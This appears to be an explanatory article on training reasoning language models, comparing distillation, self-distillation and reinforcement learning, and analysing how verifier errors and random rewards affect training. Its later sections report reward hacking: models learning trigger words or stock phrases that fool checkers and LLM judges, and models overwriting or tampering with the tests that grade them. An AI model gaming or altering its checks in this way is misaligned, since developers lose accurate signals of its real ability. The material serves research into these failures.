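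More bits don't necessarily teach more, because many of them may have nothing to do with solving the problem. A page of random digits contains many bits, but a student would gain nothing by learning them. According to Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a teacher's solutions also pass on its formatting, its way of expressing uncertainty and its habits about when to stop. The answer checker provides only one bit, but it records whether the answer is correct, which is what the developer wants to improve.

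A teacher can also be wrong, and its detailed feedback then trains the student to copy its errors. Thinking Machines Lab calls its teacher signal "unhackable" because a student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. This protects against exploiting a reward model, but it doesn't make the teacher's behaviour correct.

### Copying the teacher's solutions

The simplest form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote:

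1. The teacher writes solutions to a set of problems.
2. If the problems have known answers, a checker removes the wrong solutions.
3. The student learns to imitate the remaining solutions.

Training a model on text written by a stronger "teacher" model works even when the developer can't see the teacher's probabilities. DeepSeek used this method to train smaller models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without any reinforcement learning afterwards. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's score.

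Guo and colleagues tested whether learning from rewards could match distillation from R1. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model, with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science, then compared it with the same base model distilled from R1.

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
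| MATH | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on every benchmark, with the largest gaps in hard mathematics and programming. Both methods started from the same base model, but the comparison excludes the compute used to train R1, the model being imitated.

A known weakness of copying solutions is that the student model learns to continue the teacher's reasoning, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, the training text contains no example of how to recover, and each later step can take it further from the situations covered in training. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to a chess novice who watches a grandmaster and sees excellent moves in positions that the novice will rarely reach.

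Even training a model on its own text can cause this problem. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on responses the model had written, it got worse at following instructions. The suggested explanation is that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's usual output, so each update changes the model a little. Because the text stays fixed, the model is gradually training on the output of a different model.

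### Scoring the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write and the teacher score. The procedure resembles GRPO with a different source of advantages:

1. The student writes an attempt and records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given to each of the same tokens.
3. The advantage of each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.
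4. Training updates the student with these advantages.

For token *y*<sub>t</sub>, the advantage is:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a question about ice cubes in a frying pan looks like an arithmetic problem. The student does the arithmetic, but the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the scoring works.

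| Part of the attempt | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| Starting the calculation without considering the heat | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| Carrying out the calculation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Giving the wrong final answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The penalty falls on the words that led the student to the wrong answer. The answer itself gets no penalty, because it follows predictably from what came before. GRPO with an answer checker would have penalized every part of the response equally.

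The teacher only has to read the attempt, which takes much less time than writing one. It can also score an unfinished attempt, whereas an answer checker needs a final answer. But *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the developer needs the teacher's token probabilities, not just its text.

The student also has to be reasonably good already because, as in reinforcement learning, training can strengthen only what appears in its attempts. Developers therefore often train the student on the teacher's solutions first, then switch to on-policy distillation. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's models for text and images, describes this sequence for the smaller models.

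The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between imitating a stronger model and learning from a reward. Alibaba started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teacher models' solutions, then trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming questions.

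| | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced larger gains than learning from a reward, with a tenth of the computing time. In the report, only distillation raised pass@64, from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. The report cites this as evidence that a teacher expands what the student can do, but each competition has 30 problems, so each increase amounts to one extra problem.

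Thinking Machines Lab broadly reproduced the distillation result. Its 8-billion-parameter student scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on solutions to 400,000 problems, then reached 70% after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The company estimates that reaching 70% through more fine-tuning would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the compute used to write the solutions is included. It did not run the longer fine-tuning, so the estimate relies on extrapolation. The company took the reinforcement learning result in its comparison from Alibaba, so its work is independent evidence that distillation works well, but not a second test of distillation against reinforcement learning.

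The teacher in that experiment was Qwen3-8B, which has as many parameters as the student and worked slightly better as a teacher than Qwen3-32B. A teacher can therefore be a model of the same size as the student that has had better training.

### Turning an error message into a teacher

Self-distillation needs no separate teacher. It uses the fact that a model can often see what is wrong with its answer once someone points out the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) turn this into a training method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO):

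1. The model writes several attempts at a problem.
2. A program runs each attempt and returns feedback, such as a division-by-zero error with the line and the input that caused it.
3. The model reads the problem again, this time with the feedback or with a correct attempt from the same group. It doesn't write a new solution. It computes how likely each token of its old attempt is now.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the feedback raised its probability and less likely if the feedback lowered it.

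If *x* is the problem and *f* the feedback, the advantage of token *y*<sub>t</sub> is:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is the formula for on-policy distillation, with the better-informed model in place of the teacher. In one example, a model wrote a Python function that listed the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was that the list shouldn't include *n*. When the model reread its answer with this feedback, it gave a lower probability to the few tokens that set the end of the range. SDPO also scores other tokens the model could have written at each position, so training can make a correction more likely as well as making the mistake less likely.

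Unlike the self-training methods that collapse, SDPO gets its feedback from running the code. The model only identifies which tokens the error message refers to.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. It solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO, which reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. The models were trained on the same problems they were tested on. Training used half of the unit tests, and the final score used all of them. This is fair to both methods, but it makes the paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 uninformative, because Claude scored 40.5% without training on these problems in this way.

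One experiment with SDPO separated the effect of the feedback's content from that of its level of detail. It averaged SDPO's scores over each attempt, so that every token received the same number, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO. Scoring individual tokens helped further, and scoring the alternatives at each position helped most. Both the error messages and the finer credit assignment therefore contributed. Accuracy also depended on the kind of feedback. After 60 steps, it was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with correct attempts alone and 48.3% with both.

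When the checker returns only right or wrong, SDPO can still use the correct attempts in a group as feedback for the others. Hübotter and colleagues tested this with two models on four sciences and the use of software tools. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%. Nearly all of this lead came from chemistry, where one model scored 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. In the eight comparisons outside chemistry, the average difference was less than half a point, and GRPO scored higher in three.

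The method also depends on how well the model can use feedback. SDPO's advantage shrank on smaller models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a Stanford student project, *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer*, Yao (2026) found something similar with a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. The model corrected at most 4.8% of its failures when given a description of what was wrong with the attempt, but succeeded 6.9% of the time when it tried again from scratch.

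Self-distillation can make models that already reason at length worse, even though its signal carries far more bits than a reward. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested it on five reasoning models, with the same model shown a correct solution as the teacher. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell by as much as 17% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% to about 50%. One possible reason is that the teacher, having seen the solution, gives low probabilities to the exploration and checking that the student needs. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. They count this as an advantage, and on their tasks it was, but cutting exploration could hurt on harder problems.

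### Does imitation generalize less well?

Benchmarks close to the training problems may make imitation look more effective than it is if the student learns solutions without learning a method that works elsewhere. Chu and colleagues made this argument in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which tested supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on an arithmetic card game and navigation tasks. As supervised fine-tuning continued, performance on unfamiliar versions of the tasks fell, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). Reinforcement learning improved performance on both familiar and unfamiliar versions.

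Later studies question how widely the title's claim holds. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues used synthetic tasks and didn't train on long chains of thought. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems when the training data is suitable.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked for the reason in the amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and on twelve other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the other tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem matched it in mathematics but fell behind elsewhere. Reinforcement learning, however, had used eight attempts per problem. Hou and colleagues therefore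 gave fine-tuning more text:

- With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had found, fine-tuning came close to it on the other tasks.
- With another 98,000 attempts that had wrong final answers, it was about equal. Hou and colleagues suggest that these attempts still contained useful intermediate steps.
- With the same total but a mixture of two authors, it did better than reinforcement learning.

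In the best mixture, 90% of the text came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B. In the smaller experiment with one solution per problem, text from the trained model also transferred better than text from Qwen3-14B alone. The stronger model was therefore the worse teacher, perhaps because its solutions were less like what the student would write.

These results refute the idea that imitation can't generalize, but the imitated text came mostly from a model that had learned from rewards. Some of the measured gap may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions mostly have ten options, the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, far below what random guessing would score. It probably failed to give answers in a format the scoring program could read. The model trained with rewards scored 45.7%, and this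 test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' average scores.

Many developers fine-tune a model first and then use reinforcement learning, but the evidence on this order is mixed. According to the survey, some studies found that fine-tuning made later reinforcement learning less effective. Another study found that the reported advantages of more elaborate combinations came from bugs in the training software. After the bugs were fixed, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did best.

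### Where the teacher's ability comes from

Distillation requires a teacher that already has the skill, and both R1 and Qwen3-32B had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning. When distillation outperforms learning from a reward, its success is therefore partly due to the rewards used earlier to train the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrated this dependence by training Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then using the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than ten steps. In a variant, the student came close to the teacher after training on 5,120 attempts at a single problem. Teacher and student had the same size and pre-training, so everything the student gained had originally come from rewards.

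The company thinks reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to search for strategies that work. Once one is found, a teacher model can pass it on without the failed attempts. DeepSeek's comparison fits this account. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.6% on AIME after distillation, so it was clearly large enough to learn the skill, but more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning took it only to 47.0%.

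The reward only partly explains the teacher's performance, though. With similar checks and a base model about twenty times as large, R1-Zero reached 77.9%, and much of the 31-point difference probably comes from the base model. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond what existing models can do may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

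Self-distillation from error messages is a partial exception, because no stronger model is involved. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiment, the trained model eventually became more accurate than the original model had been when it was shown feedback. They also tried SDPO on single problems so hard that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving them in 64 attempts. SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. The learning signal still came from running the program, but the error messages described the failure, so they could guide the model before its first success, which a pass-or-fail reward cannot do.

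## How accurate must the learning signal be?

Most of the signals that improved reasoning models come directly or indirectly from automatic verifiers, which make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Training still works with high rates of some errors, but others ruin a model even though they are rare at the start of training.

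### Which mistakes verifiers make

Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers. A checker that compares text, for example, may not recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. Gupta and Joshi collected audits of rule-based checkers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers. In general science, they accept 35% to 58% of right answers. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Accuracy also depends on a checker's settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

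Test suites more often accept faulty programs than reject correct ones, because they try only some of the possible inputs. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that stricter tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the stricter tests were also faulty. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests. Tests can also reject correct programs. When language models wrote the tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests wrongly rejected the reference repair.

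Even a proof checker verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone translated the problem incorrectly, a model that proves the resulting statement earns a reward for solving a different problem.

Judging models lean towards accepting, though not always. Gupta and Joshi report these error rates:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
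| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on a set with artificially altered wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

Some judges also approve responses that contain no solution. Llama-3-70B accepted, on average, 80.6% of responses that consisted only of a meaningless symbol or a stock opening phrase, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%.

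### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of right ones, at random. A right attempt then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. A perfect verifier would give them 1 and 0, so the errors have shrunk the gap from 1 to 0.7. In general, with false-positive rate FP and false-negative rate FN, the gap is:

$$J = (1 - \text{FN}) - \text{FP}$$

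The gap carries over to GRPO's advantages. If the model solves a problem half the time, the expected difference in advantage between right and wrong attempts in a large group falls from 2.00 to 1.41.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to predict the course of training. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt at a problem is wrong, *η* the learning rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, *p* changes over time as follows:

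$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except *J* and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of learning:

- **Above zero.** Wrong attempts become rarer until they disappear. Errors slow this down but don't change where it ends. With a *J* of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.
- **At zero.** Right and wrong attempts earn the same on average, so the model drifts without improving.
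- **Below zero.** Wrong attempts earn more, and training makes the model worse.

The rule-based checker in the table above has a *J* of 0.90, and the judging model has a *J* of 0.50. If their errors were random, a model trained with either one could reach the same final accuracy.

Even when *J* is positive, the signal can be very noisy on hard problems. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the verifier in the example accepts an average of 0.8 right attempts and 9.9 wrong ones per hundred, so about 12 of every 13 accepted attempts are wrong. Training still favours right attempts on average, but many samples are needed for the effect to show.

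### Testing the prediction

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly altered the unit test results. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table shows its accuracy after training, averaged over five runs.

| FP | FN | *J* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
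| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

These runs differed only in the accuracy of the reward, which is the comparison that was missing for R1-Zero. Accurate rewards added 8.0 points and uninformative ones added 0.6, so nearly all of this model's improvement depended on the rewards being informative.

The evidence that errors affect only the speed of learning is weaker. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, while the noisy runs were still behind, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether those runs would have caught up.

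False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same *J*. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for the last stage of training, but by that formula the run without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. The standard deviation of the rewards explains this better. While most attempts are wrong, accepting 70% of the wrong ones makes the rewards vary much more than rejecting 70% of the few right ones. At the model's starting accuracy, *σ* is 0.44 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. GRPO divides the gap by *σ*, so the result is smaller in the first case.

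Models seem to tolerate even more noise in mathematics. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. With 40% of questions reversed, *J* averages only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. Training failed when 50% were reversed, which makes *J* zero on average.

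Most of that rise didn't depend on correct rewards, though. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded stock reasoning phrases without checking the answers, and the model peaked at 70.21% before declining. Accurate rewards beat phrase rewards by less than six points on this test, and reversing 40% of the accurate rewards eliminated about two-thirds of that advantage.

Other models are less tolerant of inaccurate rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions were reversed, even though *J* was still 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's poor tolerance to its weak reasoning before training. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly reports that models tolerate inaccurate rewards better on the kinds of tasks they already do well.

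### Why some studies find errors costly

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier researchers overestimated how well training tolerates wrong labels because many of their "wrong" labels were right. They re-examined a dataset whose labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked wrong. With help from GPT-5 Pro, they found that 16.4% of these labels were correct. These had been marked wrong either because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or because a checker missed an equivalent form.

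They removed these labels and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average loss over five benchmarks grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict between their findings and those of Lv and colleagues to a difference in the kind of error. When the answer key contains a mistake that the model often makes, that mistake always receives a reward of 1 and the right answer receives 0. *J* is then negative for that problem, even if its average across problems is high, and training works as it would if a majority vote had picked the wrong answer.

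Lv and colleagues also made *J* negative on the affected questions by reversing the rewards, but they rewarded every wrong answer equally instead of one recurring mistake. Their model had little opportunity to learn particular errors, because the 150 steps they plot, with a batch size of 128, cover at most about a third of their 57,000 problems. Zhu and Kang, by contrast, went through their data three times.

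In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Qwen models improved on new problems even when nearly all the labels were their own most common mistakes, while Llama models learned the wrong answers. The Qwen result is compatible with Zhu and Kang's, because a model can improve on its starting point and still do worse than one trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang's model also beat its starting point when it had one attempt per problem, but with several attempts it solved fewer problems than before training.

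Training settings explain some of the remaining disagreement. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for diverging from the starting model and no clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Rad and colleagues show that the penalty also matters, because it stops training where its pull toward the starting model balances the reward. A lower *J* weakens the reward relative to the penalty, so it lowers final accuracy as well as training speed.

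Zhu and Kang also measured the effect of human errors in training data. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Five base models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model can't exploit random errors in the learning signal, but if an error depends on what the model writes, training can make it more common. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained two base models for up to 500 steps, then measured the models' true pass@1 on 500 new sums.

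| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
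| Accepts any response with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%, so the last error left them far worse than they started. The verifier in that run never rejected a right answer, which made its *J* 1 minus the false-positive rate. Because that can't be negative, the theory for random errors predicts no collapse. But the theory assumes that every wrong attempt is equally likely to be accepted. In this run, the verifier accepted wrong attempts only if they contained the word, and then always, so training rewarded the models for using it.

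The two words led to different results because the models used each one in a different kind of response. They placed the polite word at the start of an otherwise normal solution and still did the arithmetic. Once almost every response contained the word, almost every attempt earned a reward of 1, so attempts in the same group usually received the same reward. With the programming word, the models wrote text that looked like code and then made up its output.

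Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with "conditional advantage". They compute each attempt's advantage *A*\* from the true rewards, then average it over the set *S* of attempts that contain the trigger:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A^*_i$$

A positive value means that attempts with the trigger are right more often than others. They used this measure to compare three-word phrases as triggers for OLMo3-7B. Four of their examples show how much a phrase's starting frequency can matter:

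| Conditional advantage | Attempts with the phrase before training | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |

The first two phrases were about equally strong signs of a wrong answer, but only the more common one ruined the model. The rarer one apparently disappeared because correct answers, which also earned rewards, seldom contained it. The two phrases associated with correct answers both spread and kept accuracy below what training with an accurate checker would have achieved.

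A checker that makes fewer errors can train a worse model. If a checker accepts any answer close to the true value, it rewards wrong answers on both sides of that value. Egashira and colleagues halved this range by accepting only near misses above the true value, or only those below it. The new checker made fewer errors at the start of training, but OLMo ended up clearly worse, probably because the rewards now consistently pushed its answers in one direction.

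False negatives were much less harmful. One verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included almost every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified, and both then improved at arithmetic. A model can't get around false negatives this way if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of problems, because those problems then provide no useful signal.

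These experiments used artificial errors in a single arithmetic task. On that task, the results recurred with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Reward hacking outside controlled tasks

Training against real judging models has produced similar collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe a run from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* in which 94% of the model's responses shrank to a single stock phrase that the judge accepted. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. The models found these exploits through their own sampling. Models that score individual reasoning steps can be exploited too.

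Models don't necessarily exploit the errors in real test suites. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied faulty tests in an existing set of programming problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other problems barely changed and false positives didn't increase over 800 training steps. Presumably each faulty test accepted a different mistake, so no single habit raised the reward across problems.

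Hacking is more dangerous when the model can alter the check. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. In another, only two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests through reinforcement learning alone, and their real performance stalled. Six models first learned from a teacher's solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of these began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Distillation can therefore pass on a teacher's hacking.

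Finished frontier models exploit weak checks too. According to Gupta and Joshi, Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 of them on tasks with software tools and found exploit rates from 0% to 22.3%. Stricter environments reduced the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks. The benchmark doesn't show which part of training taught the models to exploit checks, but the wide range of rates suggests that modern training doesn't inevitably lead to hacking.

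### Choosing and repairing a verifier

A developer can't judge whether a verifier is good enough from its accuracy alone. For Qwen3-1.7B, the kind of error mattered far more than the initial error rate. The model learned almost normally when the verifier accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but it lost the ability to add when the only wrong answers accepted were those containing a particular word.

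A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of responses also predicts little about how well it will train a model. Gupta and Joshi cite a specialized verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, a fine-tuned judge was more accurate than rules on fixed data, but the model learned to exploit it, and by about step 450 the model's reward no longer tracked its real accuracy. A verifier can get worse as the model improves. In a test outside training, the share of wrong answers that one verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own responses, at the start and end of training.

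Developers can correct for random errors if they know the error rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adjust GRPO's updates for false positives and false negatives separately. One of their methods needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates by sending some rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, this method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. But when Zhu and Kang tried it on labels that repeated the model's own mistakes, it didn't help, even with the true error rates.

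Training needs better information about which answers are right when the model can exploit the checker's errors. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker in one of every ten training steps undid most of the damage from errors that had only held the model back. When the model could exploit the errors, preventing a collapse required the perfect checker in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger for the faulty checker's errors and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both checkers.

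## Why can random rewards improve a model?

Random rewards are the extreme case of a noisy verifier, so training with them should teach the model nothing about which answers are right. Rad and colleagues found roughly this on Python problems, but Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found large gains on math problems in *Spurious Rewards*. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

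If random rewards produce almost three-quarters of the improvement that an answer checker does, most of that improvement didn't require any information about correctness. This weakens the common argument that the checker deserves credit because the model improved when trained with it.

### Five rewards for the same training

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the reward. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

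| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | matching the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | matching the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | matching a most common answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | putting any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The wrong-answer reward used only problems where the starting model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded attempts that repeated that answer. Shao and colleagues suggest that this helped because many wrong answers are close to the right one, so much of the reasoning behind them is sound. An attempt also had to reach a readable final answer to be rewarded. Some of the supposedly wrong answers may also have been right, as Zhu and Kang found in a similar dataset.

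Rewarding attempts at random eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points, whether the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. Rewarding none of them had no effect, as expected.

Other model families responded differently. Llama models gained little from the random, format and wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. Two versions of OLMo2-7B, a model with published training data, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Even within the Qwen family, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 training steps to benefit from random rewards.

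The results also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which took place after the training data of all these models ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Why chance should cancel out

Because GRPO subtracts the mean reward, random rewards can't improve a model just by rewarding attempts that are mostly right. Suppose six of eight attempts are right and four of the eight are rewarded at random. On average, three right attempts get an advantage of +1 and three get −1, so the pushes on right attempts cancel. The pushes on the two wrong attempts also cancel on average.

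The effects of random rewards cancel out only on average, so a single training run can still drift. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can benefit if it drifts toward writing code. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500 problems, and these answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. No program ran the code, so the model had to predict the output itself. If it always wrote code, it could therefore score higher without learning any mathematics. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

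If the share of code moved like a fair random walk, it would reach 100% in 65% of runs and fall to zero in the other 35%. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, the runs that reached 100% code would end at 60.9% accuracy and the others at 28.0%, so the average would stay at 49.4%. Luck alone can therefore produce large gains in single runs, but a reliable gain from using code requires something that biases the walk towards code.

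Shao and colleagues tested whether code was responsible for the improvement. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, so the habit helps only a model that is good at reasoning in code. They then repeated the training but withheld rewards from answers that mentioned Python. The format reward stopped helping, as expected if code explained its effect. The wrong-answer reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the only useful habit that training brings out. Avoiding repetitive text may be another.

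### Does clipping tip the balance?

GRPO's clipping rule could favour a model's common habits even when the rewards are random. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, rewards stop raising it but penalties still lower it, and the reverse holds below the lower limit. With random rewards, clipping therefore tends to pull the probability back towards its earlier value.

A token that is already very likely can never reach its upper clipping limit, because that limit is above 1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, whose upper limit would be 1.02. Clipping can push such a token's probability up but not down, so over many updates, text that was already likely becomes more likely.

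Shao and colleagues tried to confirm this by removing clipping in three ways, two of which used a single update per batch so that no token could reach a limit. Over about 650 steps, the runs with clipping wrote more code and improved by about 21 points, while the runs without it showed no robust improvement. In further runs without clipping, results varied so much with the random seed, which sets the chance events in a run, that some runs still reached high accuracy. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work, but in their February 2026 abstract they present clipping as the explanation.

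Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same main settings and got the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it could get worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because the ordinary updates are random and mostly cancel over many steps, while even a small bias from clipping can add up.

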